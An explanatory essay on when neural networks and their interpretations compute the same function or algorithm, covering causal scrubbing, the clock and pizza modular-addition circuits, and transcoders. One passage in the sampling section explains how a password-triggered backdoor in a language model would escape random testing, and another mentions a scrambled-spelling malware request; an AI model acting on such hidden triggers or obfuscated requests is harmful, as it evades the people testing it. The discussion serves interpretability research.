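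Another commenter pointed out that the problem is very general. For any abstraction that is valid on a finite set of inputs, one can build a second network that has the same values on those inputs but behaves differently on one additional input, so that the abstraction fails there. The author agreed and gave a similar construction, but did not find it surprising, since no test on some inputs can guarantee anything about others without further assumptions. The author's main complaint is that an abstraction can misrepresent the mechanism even on the inputs it covers. The post also states, without argument, the author's belief that the puzzle has no easy fix.

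Causal scrubbing can lead to the same mistake, depending on how the researcher draws the graph. If the pair (X₁, X₂) is a single node, the hypothesis that X₃ represents X₂ allows swaps between items with the same X₂. In this dataset those items also have the same X₁, so the swaps change nothing and the hypothesis passes. If X₁ and X₂ are separate nodes, the hypothesis needs an edge from X₂ to X₃, and the graph of M doesn't have one. *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions* shows that these two methods and a third, locally consistent abstractions, each accept some hypotheses that another of the three rejects.

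### Features that always occur together

The two inputs in the puzzle are an extreme case of correlated features. Suppose features g and h satisfy g(x) = h(x) for every x in D. Two items in D then share a value of g exactly when they share a value of h, so a hypothesis about g allows the same swaps as the same hypothesis about h. If the experiment only swaps whole activations between items in D, both hypotheses get the same score. More data of the same kind doesn't help, because the two features will be equal there too.

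Artificial datasets can easily contain correlations that make two different rules give the same outputs. Suppose a researcher studies induction with prompts that all have A as the third token and B as the fourth. "Copy the token that followed A" and "copy the fourth token" then give the same answer on every prompt. Varying the position of AB across prompts would distinguish the two rules.

Researchers can usually separate features in this way because they choose the network's inputs, while someone studying traffic accidents or diseases often has to wait for the right case to occur. But some features can't be separated by any input. For example, a string of parentheses has equal numbers of open and closed ones exactly when half of them are open, so choosing between these two descriptions requires evidence about the network's intermediate steps.

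An imperfect correlation between two features can also make a wrong explanation hard to detect. If the features agree on 990 of 1,000 items, only the other 10 provide evidence for choosing between them. If the wrong explanation adds 1 to the loss on each of those 10 items and nothing elsewhere, the average loss rises by only 0.01, which is easy to mistake for noise. Averaging the loss over those 10 items alone would show the full difference of 1.

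### Proof, enumeration and sampling

Researchers have several ways to show that two functions are equal, and these cover different sets of inputs. Algebraic proofs cover the most, and the short ones behind most of the rewrites researchers use hold for every possible input.

Enumeration means running both functions on every input in a finite domain. It shows whether they are equal on that domain, regardless of their internal structure, but gives no information about other inputs. It is feasible for the small transformers that Gross and colleagues studied, but not for a language model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ sequences of ten tokens.

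Sampling means comparing the functions on randomly chosen inputs. A single disagreement proves that they differ, but agreement only limits how often they are likely to differ. The two leap-year rules disagree on 30 of the years from 1 to 4000, or 0.75%. A researcher who tries 100 random years from that range has a 47% chance of finding no disagreement, and with 400 tries the chance is still 5%. More generally, after n random tries without a disagreement, one can be 95% confident that the functions disagree on less than about 3/n of inputs.

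That limit applies only to the distribution the samples came from. Suppose someone alters a language model so that it behaves differently after a particular five-token password. In text made of random tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, the chance of the password appearing at any given place is about 1 in 3 × 10²³. Sampling such text would almost certainly find no difference between the altered model and the original, but anyone who knew the password could trigger the difference immediately.

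### Deciding equivalence in general

No algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they compute the same function. This follows from Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem covers properties of the function a program computes, not properties of its code. If some computable functions have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its function has it.

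Being the constant zero function is such a property, and it is undecidable. For any program P, we can write a program Q that takes a number n, runs P for n steps, and returns 1 if P has stopped by then and 0 otherwise. Q returns 0 for every n exactly when P never stops. An algorithm that could always recognise the constant zero function could therefore determine whether any program ever stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

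The theorem only rules out a method that works for all programs, so it is still possible to prove that 2(x + 1) equals 2x + 2. The theorem also doesn't apply directly to a network with a fixed number of inputs, which always finishes after the same number of steps. There is a method for comparing networks built from linear layers and ReLUs. Each ReLU is either on, passing its input through, or off, returning 0. For any given combination of on and off, the whole network is a linear formula. An algorithm can go through every combination in both networks and check whether any input produces that combination and gives different outputs.

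The trouble is the number of combinations, which can double with each additional ReLU. There are about a million for 20 ReLUs and about 10⁹⁰ for 300. A cleverer method may avoid most of this work for particular networks, but probably not for all of them, because ReLU networks can encode logic puzzles. Take the condition "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃", where each variable is 0 for false or 1 for true. The expression

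ReLU(1 − x₁ − (1 − x₂) − x₃)

is 1 if the condition is false and 0 if it is true. A network can compute one such expression for each condition in a long list, add them up to get a total v, and return ReLU(1 − v). The output is 1 if every condition is true and 0 otherwise. On inputs of 0s and 1s, the network is therefore extensionally equal to the constant zero function exactly when the conditions can't all be true together.

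Deciding whether such a list of conditions can be satisfied is an NP-complete problem. A fast method for deciding whether any two ReLU networks are equal would solve it quickly and so prove that P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. Allowing all real numbers as inputs doesn't make the problem easier, because the same argument works if the network also subtracts each input's distance from the nearer of 0 and 1 before the final ReLU.

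These results matter mainly when f′ is not derived from f, as when a researcher writes a short program by hand and wants to show that a trained network computes the same function on all inputs. A researcher who gets f′ by splitting a sum in f into terms has little need for them, because the algebra already proves that the two functions are equal.

### Rounding errors

An algebraic proof of equality normally assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round, so the order of additions can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it then adds 8 to 1,000 and rounds 1,008 to 1,010. Real computers keep more digits but have the same problem. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 +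 (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6.

Any rewrite that changes the order of operations can therefore change the output slightly. Examples include splitting an attention layer into a sum over heads, combining two matrices into one, and writing an activation a as φ + (a − φ), where φ is an estimate of a. If each result is rounded to three significant digits, and a = 4 but the estimate is very bad, say φ = 10,000, then a − φ rounds to −10,000 and the sum is 0 instead of 4. Language models often use 16-bit formats such as bfloat16, which stores only two or three significant digits, although chips usually add up long sums with more precision.

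Such errors seldom matter for an average loss. If f and f′ differ by at most 0.00001 on every item, their averages also differ by at most 0.00001. Generated text is more sensitive. When two candidates for the next token have almost the same score, a tiny error can change which one scores higher. The model then continues from a different token, and the rest of the text may differ too.

This happens in ordinary use, even without a rewrite. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab gave a large Qwen model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, always taking the highest-scoring token. They got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The server was processing requests in batches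 of varying size, which changed the order in which it added numbers. When the researchers made the order of addition independent of batch size, all 1,000 responses were the same.

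## Same outputs and same algorithm

Quicksort and mergesort are extensionally equal, but they sort a list by different steps. Quicksort picks one item as a pivot, puts the smaller items before it and the larger ones after it, then treats each of these groups in the same way. Mergesort cuts the list in half, sorts each half by the same method, and merges the sorted halves by repeatedly taking whichever front item is smaller. If quicksort uses the first item as its pivot, the two procedures sort the list 3, 1, 4, 2 like this:

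| Procedure | After the first split | Just before the end | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quicksort | (1, 2), pivot 3, (4) | (1, 2), 3, (4) | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Mergesort | (3, 1) and (4, 2) | (1, 3) and (2, 4) | 1, 2, 3, 4 |

As a first definition, two procedures run the same algorithm if, on every input, they compute the same intermediate values and combine them in the same way. The output is the last of these values, so procedures that run the same algorithm are extensionally equal. The reverse doesn't hold, since quicksort and mergesort return the same sorted list of numbers but compute different intermediate values. But the definition is incomplete until someone specifies which intermediate values count.

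### Marr's levels and Block's machine

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels for describing an information-processing system. The computational level covers what the system computes and why. The algorithmic level covers how it represents its data and what steps it applies to them. The implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps. "It sorts lists" describes a system at the computational level, "it runs mergesort" at the algorithmic level, and an account of the chip's transistors at the implementation level. Two extensionally equal systems agree in what they compute, but they can differ at the other two levels.

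The philosopher Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) argues that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing behind it. Block imagines a machine whose programmers have stored every sensible conversation up to some length. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything said so far and prints the next line. It would answer as well as an intelligent person, but Block thought it plainly lacked intelligence because it only looks things up. His claim covers even systems that would behave the same way on every possible input, so it concerns extensional equality on the whole domain.

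Nobody could build such a machine, because with 1,000 sensible options at each of 20 turns, it would have to store 10⁶⁰ conversations. But Block's argument only requires that the machine be possible in principle. Hanoch Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but thinks that its linguistic behaviour shows this, rather than its internal processes. Both sides of this dispute over what intelligence is can accept that the machine and a person arrive at their answers differently, which is all that matters for the definition of an algorithm.

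Block held that some internal structures can't produce intelligence, but not that only one can. Similarly, someone can be sure that looking up an answer and working it out are different algorithms without having a general test for whether two algorithms are the same.

### Where one algorithm ends and another begins

The logician Richard Shore asked for such a test, a precise relation that would hold between two programs exactly when they express the same algorithm. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When are two algorithms the same?*, argue that no such relation exists. One of their examples is Euclid's algorithm for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Three versions of it find the greatest common divisor of 30 and 8, which is 2:

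| Version | Successive pairs of numbers |
|---|---|
| Replace the larger number with its remainder | (30, 8), (8, 6), (6, 2) |
| Subtract the smaller number from the larger | (30, 8), (22, 8), (14, 8), (6, 8), (6, 2), (4, 2), (2, 2) |
| Replace the larger number with its distance from the nearest multiple of the smaller | (30, 8), (8, 2) |

Euclid described finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers by repeated subtraction. Modern textbooks usually give a version that uses remainders and still call it Euclid's algorithm, although the subtraction version takes more steps and a child who hasn't learned division could carry it out. On a very simple computer that represents numbers as rows of marks, the natural way to divide is to subtract repeatedly, so the programs for the two versions could be identical.

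Blass and colleagues think that whether two algorithms are the same also depends on what someone wants them for. Suppose a program has to compute f(g(x)). It can compute g(x) once and store it, or recompute each character of g(x) whenever f needs it. Storing is faster, but recomputing takes less memory. A programmer whose computer has very little memory would treat these as different algorithms, whereas someone with a large computer might regard the choice as an implementation detail.

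Even with the person and the purpose fixed, small changes that each seem to preserve an algorithm can add up to a different one. Quicksort often stops splitting once a group has M or fewer items, and leaves these small groups to insertion sort, which puts items into place one at a time. Few people would say that changing M from 10 to 11 creates a new algorithm. But for a list of 1,000 items, raising M by one until it reaches 1,000 turns quicksort into pure insertion sort. A similar series of small changes leads from insertion sort to mergesort. If each step preserves the algorithm, and sameness carries over from one step to the next, then quicksort and mergesort are the same algorithm.

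Blass and colleagues compare the question of when two algorithms are the same to the puzzle of how many grains of sand make a pile. Because there is no sharp boundary, a precise definition of sameness has to draw some lines arbitrarily. Some cases are still clear, just as a single grain is clearly not a pile.

A stricter relation, behavioural equivalence, avoids the vagueness. Two procedures are behaviourally equivalent if they have the same possible states, the same starting states and the same rule for moving from one state to the next. How a procedure carries out a single step makes no difference. Blass and colleagues describe a procedure that asks six yes-or-no questions, choosing each one based on the previous answers, and then looks up a result. Another procedure looks up the answers to all 63 questions that could come up, then finds the result in an enormous table. The two are equivalent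 if the whole job counts as one step, but not if the state also records which questions the procedure has looked up. So behavioural equivalence is precise only after someone has decided what belongs in the state.

*Execution traces and reduction sequences* (2023) defines an algorithm as a set of execution traces, which record how a program runs. By this definition, two programs that return a true-or-false value unchanged express the same algorithm, even though they are written differently.

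Doubrovinski (2025), in *A metric on programs computing the same function*, proposes a distance between two such programs instead of a yes-or-no verdict on whether they use the same algorithm. Requiring identical code would be too strict, because adding a comment would then change the algorithm. Doubrovinski instead turns one program into the other through a chain of transformations, each of which must preserve the function of every program, not just these two. Each chain is scored by the length of the shortest description of its most complicated transformation, and the distance is the lowest score of any chain.

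Doubrovinski proves that, for every function, these distances have no upper limit. But the distance between short programs is always modest, because a single transformation can contain both programs and replace one with the other. Also, the distance covered by a chain of a thousand small changes to M is no greater than that of the most complicated change in the chain. The distance therefore does little to distinguish quicksort from mergesort, or to define the boundary between quicksort and insertion sort.

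### Testing an explanation node by node

In causal scrubbing, the nodes of the interpretation determine what counts as an intermediate value. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (2023) tests the consequences of this on small artificial graphs. The researchers wrote the graphs themselves, so they knew which hypotheses were right.

The first graph adds four random digits in the order ((x₁ + x₂) + x₃) + x₄. The researchers tested all 24 orderings as hypotheses, resampling 10,000 times. The correct ordering had a mean squared error of 0, compared with 68.2 for randomly shuffled labels. Swapping x₁ and x₂ made no difference, since their sum stays the same. Other changes raised the error, and the error grew with the number of wrong intermediate sums.

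Suppose someone wrongly thinks the graph starts by adding x₁ and x₃. That sum is 4 for both (1, 2, 3, 4) and (2, 9, 2, 5), so under this hypothesis, a researcher can swap the first node's values between the two inputs. The node actually computes x₁ + x₂, which is 3 on the first input and 11 on the second. After the swap, the graph's output for (1, 2, 3, 4) is 11 + 3 + 4 = 18 instead of 10.

All 24 orderings give the correct total for any four digits, so they are extensionally equal as complete functions. Causal scrubbing still distinguishes most of them, which conflicts with a literal reading of the post's warning that the method can't distinguish extensionally equivalent hypotheses.

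In the post's next example, the graph takes two digits from 1 to 9, computes their reciprocals, and checks whether 1/x₁ < 1/x₂. The hypothesis has one node, which checks whether x₁ > x₂. These conditions always agree for positive numbers, and the hypothesis has a loss of 0, the same as the correct hypothesis, even though the graph never compares the digits directly. Random labels have a loss of 0.49. According to a comment on the post, the conditions can disagree outside this domain, for example on −2 and 3.

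The post calls the hypothesis technically correct because its single node stands for a whole section of the graph, and that section determines whether x₁ > x₂. It would be a mistake to conclude that the section compares x₁ and x₂ directly, but that mistake is easy to make when one method seems obvious.

Shlegeris replied that readers could take the warning too far and conclude that causal scrubbing can't be used to tell whether a model runs quicksort or mergesort. A hypothesis that breaks quicksort into several nodes should fail on a model that runs mergesort.

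For example, suppose a model runs mergesort, but a researcher thinks it runs quicksort and that the part containing the sorted first half contains the items smaller than the pivot. With 3 as the pivot, those items are (1, 2) for both the list 3, 1, 4, 2 and the list 3, 4, 1, 2. Under this hypothesis, swapping the part's contents between the two runs shouldn't change the output. But the model's sorted first halves are (1, 3) and (3, 4). If the researcher puts (3, 4) into the run on 3, 1, 4, 2, the model merges it with (2, 4) and returns 2, 3, 4, 4 instead of 1, 2, 3, 4. A hypothesis with one node for "sort the list" doesn't allow this swap and would pass whichever procedure the model used.

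So the test can't distinguish between extensionally equal ways of computing the value at a node. The number and placement of the nodes determine how much of the algorithm a hypothesis specifies. In the digit sum, a correct hypothesis can leave anywhere from 2 to 24 orderings open:

| Intermediate nodes in the hypothesis | Orderings it leaves open |
|---|---|
| None | 24 |
| x₁ + x₂ + x₃ | 6 |
| x₁ + x₂ | 4 |
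| Both | 2 |

Even this slightly overstates what a passing score shows. If the first node of the graph stored 2(x₁ + x₂) and a later node halved it, the same inputs would be interchangeable, so the score wouldn't change.

*Practical Pitfalls* recommends making hypotheses more specific, because an interpretation is "only as reassuring as the most malicious implementation compatible with it". A hypothesis about every neuron would leave few alternatives, if any, but it would also be about as complicated as the network. Most useful explanations are much less detailed, and it helps to state which details they leave out. If a hypothesis treats three heads as one node, the same experiment may fit both "these three heads together sort the list" and "these three heads run mergesort", but it supports only the first.

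### Errors that cancel in the average

A hypothesis can also pass when its outputs differ from the model's. *Practical Pitfalls* gives two examples, both involving a model that makes mistakes.

In one example, the input is two bits and the correct answer is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The model returns the first bit, so it is wrong half the time. The false hypothesis is that it returns the second bit. Causal scrubbing therefore keeps the second bit and replaces the first with a random one. The model now returns a random bit, which is also wrong half the time. In the experiment, the loss was 0.50 before scrubbing and 0.51 after, a difference the researchers attribute to sampling noise.

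The post counts this as 100% of the loss recovered. The formula for loss recovered is actually undefined here, because the model does no better than shuffled labels, so the denominator is zero.

In the other example, the model does much better than chance. Each input is a list of digits followed by either +1 or −1, and the correct answer is the sum of the whole list. The model adds everything up correctly and then adds 2, so its absolute error is always 2. The false hypothesis is that the model ignores the last item, which the test therefore resamples:

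| True last item | Resampled last item | Error after resampling |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 2 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 |
| −1 | +1 | 4 |
| −1 | −1 | 2 |

The four cases are equally likely, so the average error is still 2. Random labels give 6.0, and the hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss. Squared error would have exposed the problem here, since the average would have risen from 4 to 6. It wouldn't have helped with the two bits, because every error there is 0 or 1 and squaring doesn't change those values.

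The researchers recommend checking the loss on individual items, which they say Redwood Research had started to do. They also think such cancellation is more likely when a model performs badly, because the scrubbed model then has more room to improve on some items and offset doing worse on others.

Causal scrubbing is meant to explain an average, and resampling the last item does not change that average, so one could defend the result. But a reader who took the passing score to mean that the model ignores the last item would be wrong about both its outputs and its algorithm.

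### The clock and the pizza

Unlike the artificial graphs, trained networks don't come with known answers, and researchers have disagreed about whether two networks run the same algorithm even on modular addition, a very simple task. In modular addition, a network adds two numbers and keeps the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. On a clock, the fixed number is 12, so 10 + 3 = 1.

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add numbers modulo 59. The networks they analysed in most detail represent numbers as points on circles, like the hours on a clock face. They describe two ways to compute the answer from these points.

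The "clock" algorithm, which earlier researchers had identified, adds angles. On a clock face, 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90 degrees. Their sum, 390 degrees, is the same direction as 30 degrees, where 1 is. To add angles using coordinates, the network has to multiply the coordinates, which it can do with attention.

The "pizza" algorithm takes the average of the two points instead. For any pair of hours whose sum is 1, the midpoint lies on the line through the centre at 15 degrees. A network can therefore get the answer by finding the line nearest the midpoint, like identifying a slice of pizza. This needs only averages and absolute values, which ReLUs can compute easily.

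| Pair with the answer 1 | Sum of angles | Distance of midpoint from centre |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 30° | 0.97 |
| (2, 11) | 390°, or 30° | 0.71 |
| (3, 10) | 390°, or 30° | 0.26 |

In the clock algorithm, all three pairs lead to the same intermediate value. In the pizza algorithm they don't, and the difference carries through to the scores from which the network chooses its answer. If p is the fixed number and w is 360° × k/p for some whole number k, the scores for a candidate answer c are

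clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

The extra factor in the pizza formula doesn't depend on c, so as long as it isn't zero, the same candidate gets the highest score under both formulas. The two algorithms then choose the same answers, but they give different scores and therefore usually have different losses. Whether they are extensionally equal depends on what counts as the output. Under the substitution rule, a researcher could exchange them when explaining accuracy, but not when explaining average loss.

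The factor is zero when two numbers are directly opposite each other, such as 1 and 7 on a clock, because their midpoint is at the centre whatever the answer is. With 59 numbers no two are exactly opposite, but pairs that come close are still difficult, so the networks use several circles with the numbers in different orders. When Zhong and colleagues restricted a pizza network to one circle, its accuracy was 32.8%. Accuracy was 91.4% with three circles and 100% with six. The clock network needed only three circles to reach 100%.

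Zhong and colleagues identified the algorithms partly by measuring how similarly each network's scores respond to its two inputs. The pizza algorithm treats the inputs symmetrically, unlike the clock algorithm. The similarity was 99.37% in a network with attention fixed to be uniform and 33.36% in one with ordinary attention. For single circles in the network with uniform attention, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the scores and the clock formula for about 75%. As the researchers increased the strength of attention across many networks, they saw a fairly sharp transition from pizza to clock. Some networks may combine the two, and about two thirds of the one-layer networks represented numbers in a non-circular way.

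Zhong and colleagues treat the extra factor in the scores, rather than any particular circuit, as the defining feature of the pizza algorithm. They prove that a broad class of symmetric calculations must produce such a factor. The pizza algorithm, as they define it, is therefore closer to a family of procedures that share an output pattern than to a single sequence of steps.

### One algorithm or two

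Two 2025 papers with overlapping authors reject, for different reasons, the conclusion that these networks run fundamentally different algorithms. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) accept that clock and pizza circuits can differ, but regard them as two implementations of one abstract algorithm. They compare this to breadth-first search, a way of exploring a network of connected points, which is the same method whichever data structure a programmer uses.

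The networks' abstract algorithm is an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem lets someone identify a number from several remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. This works because 91 = 7 × 13. A prime number such as 59 has no such factors, so the networks use overlapping groups of similar numbers instead of exact remainders.

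The clock face shows how combining such groups can work. Suppose the answer is 3. A wave that goes round the clock once gives 3 a score of 1, but gives 0.87 to its neighbours, 2 and 4. A wave that goes round five times also gives 3 a score of 1, but gives 0.87 to 8 and 10. If a network adds the two waves, 3 gets a score of 2 and no other number gets more than 1. The answer's lead is therefore 1 with both waves, compared with 0.13 with either wave alone.

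McCracken and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the right answer gets a clear lead when the number of randomly chosen frequencies is proportional to the logarithm of n, where n is the modulus. In their experiments, the number of frequencies grew roughly logarithmically in clock networks, pizza networks and simpler networks without attention. They could also often replace neurons with fitted waves without reducing accuracy, though the later layers of deeper transformers needed more complicated waves. This is good evidence for a shared strategy, but the networks may still combine the two inputs by different steps, because the abstract description doesn't specify those steps.

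In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined groups of neurons that respond to the same frequency in the original clock and pizza networks. In both networks, the pairs filled a disc, as they do when a network averages points, and two dimensions accounted for over 99% of the variation. If a network had already added the angles before these neurons received their inputs, all pairs with the same answer would have been at one point on the edge of a circle.

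The researchers found similar patterns across hundreds of newly trained networks and concluded that the clock circuit is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice". A network that received the two numbers' coordinates separately, rather than summed, had a different pattern, a torus (the surface of a ring). They regard the disc as a flattened torus.

If they are right, the network in the standard example of the clock algorithm doesn't run that algorithm. Their evidence bears directly on the step where the two accounts differ, and covers many more networks than a close study of one or two. But the shared disc doesn't by itself explain why Zhong and colleagues measured such different responses to the two inputs.

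*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), a study of modular multiplication, cites the 2023 work as showing that the task has multiple algorithmic solutions, and then cites the 2025 work as unifying them. These statements are compatible if the first is about how a network combines its inputs and the second is about the overall strategy. No experiment could show which is right, because they use different standards for what counts as the same algorithm. But researchers can test the claim that trained networks never add angles by examining activations.

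Causal scrubbing could easily miss the difference if a researcher used only the average loss. Suppose a researcher tests the false hypothesis that a pizza network's entire state after attention encodes only the answer. The pairs (0, 1) and (3, 10) both have the answer 1, so the hypothesis allows the researcher to swap their states. Each pair then gets the other's scores and loss. The average loss over all pairs doesn't change, so the hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss. Comparing the scores on individual pairs would reveal the mistake.

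In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) try to measure whether two models share an interpretation without first working out what it is. They make variants of each model by changing parts that don't affect its behaviour, and assume these changes preserve the interpretation. Then they check how often a model's activations are more similar to its own variant's than to the other model's. The score is 1 if the variant is closer only half the time, as chance would predict, and 0 if it is always closer.

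Sun and Toneva tested this measure on networks that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six solutions, four that sort the list and two that count to find duplicates, and generated 100 networks for each. Pairs of networks with the same solution scored high. Pairs with different sorting solutions averaged 0.43, and pairs of one sorting and one counting solution averaged 0.01. So the measure can distinguish two sorting methods and still rate them as more similar to each other than to counting.

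Sun and Toneva argue that defining an algorithm independently of any level of description leads to pathological definitions of when two algorithms are the same. Their own measure also depends on a choice, because it doesn't count differences that a linear transformation can undo. It should still distinguish a true clock circuit from a pizza circuit, since no linear transformation turns averages of points into sums of angles.

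For modular addition, the right level of description depends on what is being predicted. Whether a network averages points or adds angles matters for predicting its mistakes, because only averaging makes nearly opposite pairs difficult. The abstract algorithm is enough to estimate how many frequencies a network will need when the modulus grows from 59 to 5,900, and the estimate is the same for both circuits.

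## Trained replacements that match outputs by another route

The rewrites in causal scrubbing rearrange a network's own calculations, so algebra can prove that the outputs stay the same. Researchers can also train a new component to imitate part of a network and then explain the new component instead. Algebra doesn't guarantee equal outputs in that case, so researchers have to measure how closely the outputs match and on which inputs. The new component could also use a different algorithm even if its outputs match perfectly.

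### Transcoders

The usual target is a transformer's MLP layers, because many of their neurons respond to several unrelated features. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) replaces such a layer with a transcoder, a wider layer that imitates it. The transcoder takes the same input x as the MLP layer and estimates the layer's output y in two steps:

a = φ(W_enc x + b_enc)

ŷ = W_dec a + b_dec

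Researchers call the entries of the vector a "features". The function φ, usually ReLU or something similar, sets most of them to zero. Training brings ŷ close to y while keeping few features active at once. Researchers then label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

A sparse autoencoder has the same form as a transcoder, but it reproduces its own input instead of a layer's output. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) admits underestimating this difference when transcoders first appeared. An autoencoder only has to describe what an activation contains, while a transcoder replaces a computation. A transcoder can therefore have readable features and accurate outputs but compute those outputs differently from the layer it replaces.

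Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a cross-layer transcoder. Its features take their input from the residual stream at one layer, but they can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. The estimate for the third layer, for example, is

ŷ₃ = W₁₃a₁ + W₂₃a₂ + W₃₃a₃,

where a₁ contains the features at layer 1 and W₁₃ converts them into a contribution to layer 3.

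Cross-layer transcoders make explanations shorter, because several layers in a row often strengthen the same feature. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders gave a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version collapsed into features at layer 1. Ameisen and colleagues point out that this also changes the causal structure. In the longer explanation, Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and the two kinds then reinforced each other. The shorter explanation doesn't show this, so if the model works that way, the shorter explanation misrepresents the mechanism.

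Replacing all of a model's MLP layers with transcoders gives a replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues tested one for an 18-layer language model, using a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million features. To leave out easy tokens, they chose ones that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The replacement model's top prediction matched the original's on 50% of them. One reason for the mismatches is that errors compound across layers. Each layer's error changes the input to the next layer, whose features then receive activations unlike those they were trained on.

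Such figures depend heavily on the model and the prompts. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a replacement of a 0.6-billion-parameter model. *DifFRACT* (2026) trained transcoders on 32 MLPs in an image generator, then replaced all 32 with the transcoders. The new images kept the composition and style of the originals but differed in textures, small objects and sharp edges. None of these replacements is extensionally equal to its original, so the substitution rule doesn't apply to them.

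### An exact match on one prompt

Ameisen and colleagues remove the mismatch for one prompt at a time. For a prompt p, they build what they call a local replacement model:

1. Run the original model on p. Store its attention weights, the numbers its normalisation steps divide by, and the output of every MLP layer.
2. Run the transcoder on the original model's activations. At each layer and token, subtract its estimate from the true MLP output to get an error.
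3. Replace the MLP layers with the transcoder, fix the attention weights and divisors at their stored values, and add each error back as a constant.

On p, the local replacement model has exactly the same activations and outputs as the original. The error terms absorb whatever the transcoders fail to capture (*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, 2026).

This resembles the estimate-plus-residual rewrite, which recalculates the residual for each input and so equals the original function everywhere, but here the residual is a constant. Suppose a layer computes x² and its transcoder computes 2x. For an input of 3, the layer gives 9 and the transcoder gives 6, so the error is 3 and the local replacement is 2x + 3. It matches the layer at 3, but at 4 it gives 11 instead of 16.

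The local replacement model therefore satisfies the substitution rule for the single prompt p, so a researcher can explain it in place of the original model on p, but not on other prompts.

An estimate plus its residual always matches the original exactly, so the match is no evidence that the estimate is good. Causal scrubbing can't provide that evidence on this domain either, because with only one input it can only replace an activation with itself.

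The size of the errors is more informative. With attention and normalisation fixed, each feature's input is a sum of contributions from earlier features, the prompt's tokens and the error terms. Ameisen and colleagues draw these contributions as an attribution graph and trace influence back from the output. For one prompt, 61% of the influence came from the prompt's tokens and the rest from error terms, compared with only 37% from the tokens when they used ordinary transcoders. For a request to write malware disguised by scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes at the scrambled words were errors, so the researchers couldn't trace the source of the model's refusal.

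Because the attention weights are fixed, an attribution graph also doesn't explain why the model attended to a particular word, which is the interesting part of induction. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally" without showing why the model attended to it. Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts for which this omission made their graphs essentially useless.

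### Nudging both models

Ameisen and colleagues test whether the local replacement model works like the original by making the same change to both and comparing the effects. They call agreement between the effects "mechanistic faithfulness."

In the x² example, raising the input from 3 to 3.1 raises the layer's output by 0.61 but the local replacement's by only 0.2. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function near a chosen point. This is a little generous, because a first-order Taylor approximation of x² at 3, which is 6x − 9, matches both the value and the slope, while adding a constant error only guarantees the value.

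When the researchers changed features in the 18-layer model, the effects one layer later were fairly similar in the original and its replacement, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the changes point in the same direction) and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The differences grew considerably over later layers. The researchers kept attention weights fixed in both models, so this test leaves out any effects that depend on changes in attention.

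Ameisen and colleagues also removed features one at a time on 20 prompts and recorded what happened to later features. The graph's predicted influence had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual effect. This is good evidence for short stretches of a graph but much weaker evidence for chains that run through many layers, where they report that their predictions were much worse.

### A feature that memorises one input

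Olah's toy model shows how a transcoder can come to use the wrong mechanism. The layer to be imitated takes the absolute value of each coordinate:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ).

In the training data, each coordinate is either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data learns almost exactly the right features, one for each coordinate's positive values and one for its negative values.

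Olah then makes one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), appear repeatedly. The transcoder now learns an additional feature that responds specifically to p and produces p. A simple version of it is

p · ReLU(p·x − 2),

where p·x is the sum of the first three coordinates. At p the sum is 3, so the ReLU gives 1 and the output is p. That is correct, because p is its own absolute value. Nearby inputs expose the difference:

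| First three coordinates of the input | True layer | Memorising feature |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| (0.9, 1, 1) | (0.9, 1, 1) | (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) |
| (1, 0.9, 1) | (1, 0.9, 1) | (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) |

In the true layer, each output depends only on its own input. In the memorising feature, every output depends on the sum of all three. The Jacobian records this. It is a matrix whose entry in row i and column j gives the rate at which output i changes with input j. At p, the first three rows and columns are

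| True layer | Memorising feature |
|---|---|
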